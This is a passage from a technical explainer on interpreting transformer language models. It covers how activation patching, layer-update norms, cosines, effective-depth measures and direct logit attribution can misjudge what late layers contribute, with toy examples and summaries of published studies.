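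Patches at the last token changed almost nothing up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, they changed which panel position the model used. It gave the letter that the target's image had at the position that was correct in the source run. From layer 30 on, it gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. The question alone, or the layout of the source image alone, determined the answer in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. So in this model, the last token encodes the panel position well before it encodes the letter, and most of the computation in between happens in the last third of the layers.

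### Addition inside one MLP block

In retrieval tasks, attention heads are still at work after recovery would have reached 1. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for an MLP block, whose increment is zero by construction. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

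The first patches replaced whole states at the last token. At layer 15, a state from "two days after Monday" pasted into "five days after Thursday" gave "Saturday", or Thursday plus two, 81% of the time. So the number of days had reached the last token by layer 15, but the starting day had not. Patches at the starting day's position stopped working after layer 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. From about layer 18 on, a patch at the last token transferred the final answer.

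Whole-state patches can't show what happens next, because the remaining step takes place in the MLP block of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to learn a small subspace, of 8 to 16 dimensions, for each variable. Swapping only the part of the state in that subspace should change one variable, such as the starting month, and leave the rest unchanged. Just before the MLP block, such swaps worked for both inputs in 93 to 99% of cases on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swaps in a separate subspace for the result worked in 85 to 98% of cases.

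However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows a weakness of subspace patches, which can change the output as intended by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. But Feucht and colleagues also had evidence from ablation. They found 28 neurons in this block, 0.2% of the total, that write to the subspace for the result. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. A whole-state patch would have the same effect before this block as after it.

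The model hasn't finished computing the answer after layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the transfer never made a month more likely. Layer 18 had computed a number, which later layers would have turned into "February".

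Those later layers can also get the conversion wrong. Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is well above 12. In 63% of interventions with month questions that it had answered incorrectly, the transferred result was still the correct sum. In these cases the addition had worked but the conversion had failed, so whether the answer was right depended on the layers after 18. A patch between two month questions would not show that these layers contribute anything.

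Tools that read the state directly can lag behind patching for similar reasons. In Qwen2.5-7B, on multiplication problems such as 7 × 24, patches fully transfer the answer by layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the output of the logit lens, which applies the final readout to an intermediate state, has barely begun to change. Part of this gap could come from computation that the last layers still have to do. But the answer may also be complete already and written in directions that the final readout doesn't use, so the lag alone doesn't show whether the computation is finished.

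### Patching with the later layers held fixed

A residual-stream patch can be made sensitive to the computation that remains by fixing the outputs of later blocks so that they can't respond to it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced causal tracing, found strong effects at the last token just before the prediction and called them "unsurprising". The more interesting effects were at the last token of the subject, in earlier layers of GPT-2 XL. To see what these depended on, the paper restored a clean state there while holding the later MLP blocks at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention blocks fixed instead produced no such transition. The effect of the low-layer states had therefore depended on later MLP blocks transforming them.

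The same procedure distinguishes the two toy models. We patch the last token between the layers but hold the second layer at its corrupted output. In the model that copies and then writes, the second layer still contributes −3, so recovery falls from 1 to 0. In the model that writes immediately, the second layer contributes nothing either way, so recovery stays at 1.

In GPT-2 small, the equivalent test is to patch the last token's residual stream at the start of layer 9 while holding the outputs of layers 9 to 11 at their corrupted values. Recovery should be close to 0, because the stream barely favours either name at that point and the frozen layers would still write "John". If the late layers were buffers, recovery would stay near 1.

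### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

The difference between carrying information and using it also helps explain why causal tracing was a poor guide to editing. At layer 6 of GPT-J, the usual place to edit, Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between a fact's tracing result and the success of the edit.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect. Hase and colleagues' main editing method, ROME, changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with four methods. There, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing explained at most another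 3.2%. Tracing explained the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

Their explanation is that an edit succeeds if it can override whatever the other layers contribute, and many layers seem able to do that. The toy model behaves the same way. Changing the copying layer to copy −x reverses every answer, and so does changing the writing layer to write −3x, although one layer has a recovery increment of 1 and the other has 0.

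The later paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* connects ROME-style edits to the misleading subspace patches described above. Such an edit can work by activating a normally inactive pathway, so it can succeed in a layer that plays little part in recalling the fact.

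## How can the change a layer makes to the residual stream be measured?

Recovery from a patch is zero by construction for some layers that do a lot, so researchers also measure the layer update itself. They record the residual stream before and after a layer in an ordinary run and study the difference. This needs no second prompt or intervention, so it takes little enough compute to do for every layer of a very large model. Much of the argument that late layers do little is based on these measurements.

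### Five descriptions of one update

Let h be the state at one token before a layer, u the layer update, and ‖h‖ the length of h. Five measures are common.

- The *relative update norm*, ρ = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖, is the length of the update as a fraction of the length of the state.
- The *cosine* between update and state, c = (u · h) / (‖u‖ ‖h‖), is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
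- The *parallel part* of the update is αh, where α = (u · h) / ‖h‖². The rest, u − αh, is the *perpendicular part*. The new state is (1 + α)h plus the perpendicular part, so the parallel part changes the state's length and the perpendicular part changes its direction.
- The *angle* θ between h and h + u is how far the layer turns the state.
- The *change along the readout direction* is d · u.

The norm, the cosine, the parallel-perpendicular split and the angle contain only two independent numbers between them. Given ρ and c, α is ρc, the perpendicular part is ρ√(1 − c²) times as long as the state, and

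tan θ = ρ√(1 − c²) / (1 + ρc)

as long as 1 + ρc is positive. A study that reports the norm, the cosine and the angle has therefore not collected three separate pieces of evidence. The readout measure is independent of all of them, because none of the others involves d.

Some studies use a variant of the readout measure that follows one logit instead of the difference between two. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) takes the unembedding vector of the token the model finally predicts and measures how much of the state lies along it at every layer. A layer that raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally would change this measure without favoring either one.

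### A small update that changes the answer

The earlier two-dimensional example, with its coordinates swapped, shows how a small update can flip the answer. The state is (100, 1), the readout direction is (0, 1), and the update (0, −2) moves the logit difference from +1 to −1. None of the three measures indicates the flip: the relative norm is only 0.02, the cosine between the update and the original state is about −0.01, and the angle between the old and new states is 1.1 degrees. The final normalisation can't undo the flip, because the new state (100, −1) has the same length as the old one.

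Suppose instead that the update is (100, 1), equal to the state. The relative norm is then 1, fifty times larger than before, and the state becomes (200, 2). If this is the last layer, the final normalisation divides by twice as much, so the logits are the same as they would have been without the layer.

| Update | Relative norm | Cosine | Angle | Change along readout | Normalised logit difference (1 before the layer) |
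|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1.1° | −2 | −1 |
| (100, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0° | +1 | 1 |
| 100 in a third direction, which the readout ignores | 1 | 0 | 45° | 0 | 0.71 |

The parallel update also shows a weakness in d · u, which is +1 for this layer. Direct logit attribution divides every contribution by the same final r(H), so it would attribute half of the logit difference to this layer, even though removing the layer would change nothing. A safer method is to normalise the state before and after the layer, compute the logit difference from each, and subtract, as in the last column of the table.

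A parallel update earlier in the stack matters more. Later layers read a normalised copy of the state, so if the update doubles the state's length, the next layer still adds the same vector, but that vector turns the state only about half as far.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, found sizeable parallel parts in the updates of trained models. To test how much each part matters, they rescaled either the parallel or the perpendicular part in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Removing the perpendicular part of the attention outputs raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing that of the MLP outputs raised it by millions. The attention result is not very surprising, because attention without a perpendicular part can only lengthen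 or shorten each state, so almost no information can pass between tokens.

The model tolerated changes to the parallel parts much better, but for the MLP blocks, performance collapsed quickly once the scaling factor left the range from 0 to 1. This may be partly because a state's length affects all later updates. Because He and colleagues edited all layers at once, their results don't show how much the parallel parts matter in the late layers.

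An update can also be split without reference to the state's direction. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) separates the part that a restricted function of each token's own state can approximate from the remainder. Most layers behave approximately like such a function, but the size of the remainder is strongly associated with changes in the output.

### The middle of Llama 3.1 70B

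Csordás and colleagues measured relative norms and cosines throughout Llama 3.1 70B, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The relative norm is fairly steady in the first half of the model and drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again. The last third of this model therefore includes both a long stretch of layers with small relative updates and a few layers with large ones.

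The cosine changes at about the same depth as the norm. It starts near zero, is mostly positive for a while, and is then largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turns positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine as strengthening an existing one. On this interpretation, the first half of the model erases a good deal, and the second half mostly strengthens existing features.

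They state two limits to this interpretation. One is that a layer can do several things at once. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions, the state is (10, 1, 0) and the update is (0.1, −1, 1). The layer has slightly strengthened the first feature, erased the second and added the third. The cosine between the state and the update is zero, because the first two changes contribute +1 and −1 to the dot product, and the third contributes nothing because the state had no component in that direction.

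The other limit is that models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions (called superposition), so the features can't all be perpendicular. If a new feature's direction has a cosine of −0.2 with the current state, a layer that only adds that feature will look like it is mildly erasing the state.

Ten problems is a small sample, but Csordás and colleagues found similar results in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. The cosines also looked similar in the Qwen 3 models, but the norms differed. Late contributions shrank less in Qwen 3 14B than in Llama, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers contributed more than the early ones.

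### Other models and tasks

Curth and colleagues repeated both measurements on their family stories in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models. Most of the models again had smaller relative updates in later layers and cosines that rose after the middle. The main exception was Phi-1, where the cosine trend seemed reversed. The middle layers' updates were nearly perpendicular to the state, so the strong erasing phase in Llama 3.1 70B may be less general than the later rise in cosine.

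Curth and colleagues found only a small, inconsistent difference between easy and hard stories in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on the task, the cosine was markedly lower for stories with longer chains of relations in almost all models. They take the lower cosine as a sign of more novel computation on harder problems, though they consider these measures harder to interpret than patching or the logit lens.

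The measured change also depends on the architecture. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten architectures from scratch at about 400 million parameters and measured the angles between states at different depths. The late states became increasingly similar in the standard pre-norm design, but not in two newer designs, hyper-connections (which have several parallel residual streams) and attention residuals (in which each layer reads a learned mixture of all earlier outputs). Large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 now use related designs, so results from Llama may not carry over to them.

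But the angles are not strictly comparable across these designs. With attention residuals, the recorded state is a fresh mixture at every layer, so a change in the mixing weights can turn it a long way. In a variant that groups layers into blocks, the states change sharply at the block boundaries, where the architecture saves the running sum and starts a new one. That reset probably accounts for part of the turn. The same study's tests of skipping and swapping layers are better evidence than the angles alone, and they suggest that late layers matter more in the two newer designs.

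The studies agree that in the second half of the layers of ordinary pre-norm models, updates usually become smaller relative to the residual stream and more aligned with it. They agree less about where these changes begin and how large they become.

### Two meanings of effective depth

Some researchers condense these profiles into a single number, the effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define it as the layer at which the average cosine turns from negative to positive. They measured it in twelve Qwen-2.5 models and derivatives, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on commonsense questions, GSM8K and competition maths. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the sign changed between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. This relative position did not shift consistently with model size, task difficulty or training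 for long written reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the number of "ineffective" layers grows with model size.

The layer at which a model seems to finish its computation depends heavily on the definition. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the cosine gives layer 46. The logit lens, used to find where the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one, gives layers 57 and 59 under two different criteria. Since the prediction is still changing substantially at layer 57, it isn't clear that the model has finished at layer 46.

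The cosine version can also be unstable. On GSM8K, it gives layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the same architecture. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability, especially in the logit-lens versions. For one model, one of these versions gives layer 1 on one task and layers 20 and 24 on the other two.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for something quite different. They compare the states at every pair of layers over 10,000 passages, with a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores any overall rescaling or rotation of the states. If s(k) is the average similarity between layers k apart in a model with L layers, the effective depth is

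D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) s(k))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. This is the same as 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If all the states were unrelated, D would be L, and if they were all the same, D would be 1.

By this measure, Qwen3.5-27B has an effective depth of 1.34 out of 64 layers. It would be easy to conclude that the model wastes nearly all of them, but Gahtan and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. Suppose every layer adds something equally large and entirely unrelated to what the other layers add. The state after layer m still contains everything that was in the state after an earlier layer l, and the similarity between the two works out at l/m. Averaging over all pairs gives

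D = 2L / (L + 1)

which is below 2 however deep the model is. For 64 layers it is 1.97. A value near 2 is therefore what the best possible use of every layer would look like on this scale.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this reference, by 20% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues traced most of the gap to correlation between the updates of different layers, and ruled out unequal update sizes and the persistence of the initial state as explanations. Correlated updates are some evidence of repetition, but networks with random weights had similar D/L values. For example, OLMo-2-13B had a D/L of 0.029 both before and after training. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the models with lower D/L scored higher on knowledge and science questions, although they were also larger and often deeper. A low D/L is very weak evidence about whether a layer is useful.

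### Why late updates look small

Part of the decline in relative norm would occur even if no layer became less active. Csordás and colleagues explain that all blocks write outputs of about the same expected size at the start of training, because their inputs are normalised. The stream grows as it accumulates these outputs. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

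If every update has the same length and is perpendicular to all earlier ones, the residual stream's length grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the relative norm of the next update after l updates is 1/√l. This is about 0.32 after 10 updates, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80. Such growth would explain a gradual decline in relative norm, but not the sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, so something else must change there.

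The same growth makes successive states look alike. In this case the cosine between the states before and after the next layer is √(l/(l + 1)), which passes 0.95 at l = 10. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies certain late layers as "idle", such as layers 23 to 28 of one model, because successive states have a cosine above 0.95. In the simple case, the cosine at layer 23 would be about 0.98, even though every layer adds something completely new.

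Real states also tend to share a large component that is the same on every prompt. Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine between neighbouring states in Llama 3.1 70B was high throughout and often close to 1, which they attribute to this component. They found the cosine between state and update much more informative, but a large shared component can dominate that too. In the example with state (100, 1), the answer depends on how the update relates to the 1, which the 100 obscures.

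Comparing layers' updates with one another keeps the accumulated state out of the measurement. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) used this method and found that in some models the updates of adjacent layers systematically point in partly opposite directions. A comparison with the whole state could easily miss this.

### What averaging over tokens hides

A layer may act at only a few tokens, as the name movers of GPT-2 small do at the last token of the John and Mary sentence. Averaging over all tokens can hide such a change. If a layer turns the final state of a 50-token prompt by 30 degrees and the other 49 states by 1 degree each, the average is only 1.6 degrees. On the longer family stories, Curth and colleagues found slightly larger updates in some middle and late layers when they averaged over all tokens. They did not find this at the final token, where they would have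 expected most of the relevant computation.

A single unusual token can also distort averages. Many models develop an enormous state at the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues measured a peak at layer 2 of 310 times the usual length. When they left this position out, the model's gap to the reference value grew from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B, the only model above the reference, fell below it once they normalised each token's state before averaging. So a comparison between models may reflect differences in the first token's state more than differences in how their layers compute.

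### The same function with a different stream

There is a more basic problem with using the length of the state. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that it is possible to rescale the stream by a different factor at every depth and still have a network that computes the same function. Let aₗ be any positive number for each layer. The new network's states are aₗhₗ, and its layers follow the rule

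new hₗ₊₁ = (aₗ₊₁ / aₗ) × (new hₗ + aₗuₗ)

The blocks read a normalised input, which is the same for aₗhₗ and hₗ, so they still compute uₗ. The expression in brackets is then aₗ(hₗ + uₗ), or aₗhₗ₊₁, and multiplying by the ratio gives aₗ₊₁hₗ₊₁. The final normalisation removes the last factor, so the logits don't change.

Mazaheri doubled the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 on. This changed no logit by more than 0.000014, but it exactly doubled a diagnostic based on how the final state responds to the state at layer 19. He therefore rejects any measure that such a rescaling would change, and takes his own measurements after the model's final normalisation.

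The same test applies to the measures here. In the earlier example, the update (0, −2) changes the state from (100, 1) to (100, −1). Doubling the stream just after this layer makes the new state (200, −2), so the difference between the states before and after is (100, −3).

| Measure | Original network | Rescaled network | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update norm | 0.02 | 1.00 | no |
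| Cosine between update and state | −0.01 | 0.999 | no |
| Parallel part, as a multiple of the state | −0.0002 | 0.9996 | no |
| Length of the perpendicular part, relative to the state | 0.02 | 0.04 | no |
| Change along the readout direction | −2 | −3 | no |
| Angle between successive states | 1.1° | 1.1° | yes |
| Logit difference read from the normalised state | 0.014 to −0.014 | 0.014 to −0.014 | yes |

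The update now looks fifty times larger, and what was a slight erasure now appears to be almost pure strengthening, even though the network's output for each input hasn't changed. Effective depth based on CKA is also unchanged, because CKA ignores overall scale. Recovery from patching stays the same too, because it depends only on the logits.

The norm and cosine can still be meaningful for a given Llama model despite this argument. Mazaheri notes that an ordinary skip connection passes the state on with a factor of exactly 1, so it can't do this rescaling. The rescaled network computes the same function but has a different architecture. One could also recover the original norm and cosine by counting only what the blocks write, relative to the state they write it into. But the argument does rule out treating the size of hₗ₊₁ − hₗ as a property of the function the model computes, and it makes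 comparisons risky between architectures that scale their skip connections differently.

### Does the angle predict which layers matter?

The angle passes the rescaling test but is still a poor guide to a layer's importance. A common score based on it is 1 minus the cosine between the states before and after a layer. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this score can be arbitrarily small for a layer the model depends on completely. For any set of distinct inputs with labels, some transformer gets every answer right but gets every answer wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed.

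The construction requires the crucial layer to make a tiny change that later layers amplify, and other layers to make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer. Both are plausible in trained models. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo has a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

Hinostroza and colleagues compared the score with the accuracy lost when they removed each of the middle 28 layers of three models. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Even a good predictor would often miss the exact rank among 28 layers, but the score did only slightly better than random ranking, which would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

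About half of OLMo's layers come after layer 16. Amplification needs later layers, so there is less opportunity for it near the end of the stack. No layers follow the last one, so the change it makes to the normalised readout is exactly its effect on the logit difference. For any earlier layer, that change leaves out whatever the remaining layers do in response.

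## What does the sign of a layer's contribution tell us?

Researchers use "negative contribution" for at least five different quantities, and one component can be negative on some of them and positive on others. In GPT-2 small, attention layers 10 and 11 move the logit difference away from the right answer. Based on this negative contribution, the TransformerLens tutorial describes the layers as "actively harmful", and Florencio and Barton suspected confusion or overfitting.

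### Five quantities that can be negative

In the table, c is the vector that a component (a head, a block or a whole layer) adds to the stream at the last token, LD is the logit difference, and h is the state before a layer with update u.

| Quantity | Formula | Relative to | What a minus sign shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | d · c / r(H) | one prompt and a pair of tokens | c points towards the wrong token of the pair |
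| Effect of patching the component's output | (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) | a pair of prompts and a pair of tokens | the component's clean output moves the corrupted run further from the clean answer |
| Recovery increment | recovery from a patch just after the layer − recovery from a patch just before it | a pair of prompts, a pair of tokens and the patched position | at this position, the state after the layer restores less than the state before it |
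| Ablation effect | LD intact − LD ablated | the replacement value and a pair of tokens | the model favours the right token more with the replacement than with the component |
| Cosine with the stream | (u · h) / (‖u‖ ‖h‖) | the incoming state | the update partly cancels the state, whatever that does to the answer |

A recovery increment is often negative for a harmless reason. In GPT-2 small, recovery at the second "John" falls from about 1 to about 0 around layers 6 to 8 because the information moves to the last token. The increments at the second "John" are therefore negative, even though these layers are essential to the right answer. Layer 10, by contrast, has a negative attribution, but recovery at the last token barely changes there, because head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" whether the patch comes just before it or just after.

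The other measures can also give conflicting results for a single component. We'll define the logit difference as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", and ignore normalisation. Suppose the MLP block in the last layer always contributes −2 to this difference, which favours "John", and also adds 1 in favour of whichever name is right. The block then contributes −2 + 1 = −1 in the clean run, where "Mary" is right, and −2 − 1 = −3 in the corrupted run, where "John" is right. Suppose also that the whole model's logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run.

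- The attribution in the clean run is −1.
- Patching the block's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3 to −1, so the patching effect is 2/6, or +0.33.
- The recovery increment is 0, as it is for any MLP block at the last token.
- Replacing the output with zero in the clean run raises the logit difference from 3 to 4, so the ablation effect is −1.
- Replacing it with its average over the two runs, −2, lowers the logit difference to 2, so the ablation effect is +1.

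These results are all correct, and they differ because attribution and zero ablation include the standing preference, while patching and mean ablation remove whatever is the same in both runs. The plus signs are the relevant ones if the question is how the block responds to the repeated name.

### Calculating direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the most common source of claims about negative layers, partly because it needs only one ordinary run of the model. The method has five steps.

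1. Run the model on a prompt and save the input embedding and everything that each component adds to the stream at the last token. These vectors add up to the final state H.
2. Choose a right and a wrong token and compute the readout direction d for that pair.
3. If the model uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, subtract from each saved vector the mean of its own coordinates. This is equivalent to centring H, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Models with RMSNorm skip this step.
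4. Divide every vector by r(H), the size of the complete final state.
5. Take the dot product of each result with d.

The shares then add up to the logit difference, apart from the constant from the normalisation's bias. A whole layer's share is the reading after the layer minus the reading before it, with both states divided by the same r(H).

The fourth step is an approximation if the aim is to know what would happen without the component, because removing c would also change the divisor. The exact direct effect, with all other components' outputs held fixed, is

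DE(c) = d · H / r(H) − d · (H − c) / r(H − c)

A layer's direct effect can have the opposite sign to its attribution. Suppose the state before the last layer is (100, 1), the second coordinate is the readout direction, and normalisation rescales every state to length 100. The layer adds (100, 0.5), which gives (200, 1.5). Its attribution is 0.5 × 100/200, or +0.25. But the normalised logit difference falls from 1 to 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The layer added 0.25 towards the right answer, but it also doubled the state's length, so normalisation cut the earlier layers' contribution from 1 to 0.5.

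Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the attribution with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The average error was 49% of the direct effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the variable divisors with fixed ones, one normalisation at a time. The resulting model had zero error, as it must when the divisor does not depend on the state.

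An error of 49% could easily reverse the sign of a small contribution. However, Baroni and colleagues followed the logit of the correct token alone, and the error may be smaller for a logit difference. Subtracting the attribution from the direct effect leaves

d · (H − c) × (1/r(H) − 1/r(H − c))

so the error is proportional to whatever score remains without the component. In one TransformerLens example the logit of "Mary" is 18.09, but it exceeds that of "John" by only 2.74. On another task, completing a range of years with a later year, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared attributions of individual neurons with direct effects from path patching and found that they differed only in magnitude. The minus signs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 are also safe from this objection, since Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, which recalculates the final normalisation.

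### Negative against which wrong answer?

The readout direction depends on the wrong token as well as the right one. In the same TransformerLens example, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70.1%, and the next candidates are "the" (4.7%) and "John" (4.5%). Suppose one more update adds 1 to the logit of "Mary", 2 to the logit of "John" and nothing to the other logits.

| | Before | After | Change |
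|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" minus "John" | 2.74 | 1.74 | −1 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 2.71 | 3.71 | +1 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 70.1% | 76.4% | +6.3 points |

The contribution lowers the right answer's score relative to "John" but raises it relative to "the", and it makes the right answer more likely overall. A component that raises the scores of all names could have this effect. The contribution is harmful only for the choice between the two names, which is a small part of what the model has to get right.

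A logit difference can also fall either because the right token's logit fell or because the wrong token's logit rose. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately. For the update above, that check would show that the update raised the logit for "Mary". For head 10.7, which attends to "Mary" and writes against it, the check should show a lower logit for "Mary".

Following only the right token's logit avoids having to choose a wrong answer, but it ignores competition, since a component can make "Mary" less likely just by raising other tokens' logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces a single logit back through the layers, and it lists suppression as a blind spot for a similar reason, which is that the method stops before the step that turns logits into probabilities. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) subtract the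 average unembedding column over the whole vocabulary instead of a particular wrong token's column. A positive share then means that the component raised the token's logit more than the average token's.

### How averaging changes the sign

Averaging over prompts can create or remove the sign of a contribution. A simple example is the constant that attribution leaves out, the bias of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, this bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, which counts as −1 on prompts where "Mary" is right and +1 where "John" is right. TransformerLens runs every sentence with each name as the right answer, so the bias averages to zero. If it used only prompts where "Mary" is right, the bias would look like a consistent push towards the wrong answer.

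The MLP block in the earlier example even changes sign. Its contribution towards the correct name is −1 when "Mary" is right and +3 when "John" is right. Averaging over the balanced pair cancels the block's standing preference for "John" and leaves +1, its response to the task.

Averaging can hide a real effect too. If a head adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average is zero, although it might decide the answer every time. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some places in the image tended to have large negative ones at others, so their net contributions hid much of what they did. This correlation weakened with depth. That trend may not carry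 over to transformers, but positive and negative contributions can cancel in them too.

A positive total can also contain a negative part within a single prompt. Chen and colleagues started from direct logit attribution and traced the credit for predicting a name back to the input tokens in GPT-2 small. The second "John" received 7.3% of all the positive credit for predicting "John", even though it triggers the heads that steer the model away from that name. This seems to be because the same token also supplies a name to copy. In control sentences with no repeated name, the name in that position received 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting a different name. So the suppression was visible only as lower credit than in the controls.

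### The baseline in patching and ablation

In patching, the sign depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Head 0.10 of GPT-2 small helps to detect the repeated name, so it should have a positive effect. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second name by adding random noise to its embedding, the head had a negative effect. The effect was not negative when they replaced the name with the other name in the sentence. The noise seems to have broken the head's normal behaviour, since the head largely stopped attending to the first "John".

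The output measure also affects which contributions are detected. Zhang and Nanda patched head 11.10 and measured the probability of the right name instead of the logit difference. In the corrupted run that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, which did not reach their detection threshold of −0.027, so they missed a head that is easy to detect with the logit difference.

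Ablation replaces a component's output with a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the baseline gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. They instead used average outputs over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the ordinary task sentences would have kept any information common to all of them, such as that one name is repeated.

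An ablation effect also includes how later layers respond, so its sign is the sign of the direct and downstream effects added together. If a head directly adds 1 to the answer's score and causes a later layer to subtract 1.5, removing the head raises the score by 0.5, even though the head's attribution is positive. When these effects nearly cancel, a small error in a fast, gradient-based estimate of the patching effect can make an important component look inactive. *AtP* (2024) proposes blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This finds more of the hidden components but discards the signs of their effects.

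The sign of a component's contribution may be fairly robust to the choice of method when its effect is large. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* compared its scores with exact patching on a subset of components and prompts, and the signs agreed for every head with an appreciable causal effect. But about 900 of the 1,024 heads had negligible effects, and including them cut the rank correlation between the two methods from 0.905 to 0.39. A small negative score for a single head is therefore weak evidence about what that head does.

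Negative components also make circuits hard to evaluate. Suppose a model's positive components add 6 and its negative ones subtract 3. A proposed circuit with half the positive contribution and none of the negative would score 3, the same as the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the circuit's full output distribution with the model's. This penalises a circuit for doing too well as much as for doing badly, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

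### What a component writes may not stay in the stream

Direct logit attribution projects a component's output as if that vector reached the final state unchanged. If an early head writes v and a later head writes −v, their shares cancel and the total is still right. But the early head appears to support an answer and the later head appears to oppose it, even though together they don't change the logits.

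Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a component's output through the model they defined the *projection ratio* of a vector a on a vector b:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If b is what a head wrote and a is the stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains the head's output in full, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. If a is instead the output of a later component, a negative ratio means that this component writes against b. (The parallel part of an update, α, is the same formula with the whole incoming state as b.)

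Head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) stood out in 300 random samples of the training data. The ratio for its output rose to about 1 when the head wrote it, stayed there through layer 1, then dropped close to 0 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block consistently wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed 90.7% of L0H2's output in the median case, and in a quarter of cases they removed more than 112%, which overshoots.

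The opposite directions could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what these heads copy, without changing the heads' attention weights. After layer 2's attention block, the ratio was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The heads therefore cancel L0H2's output largely in response to it.

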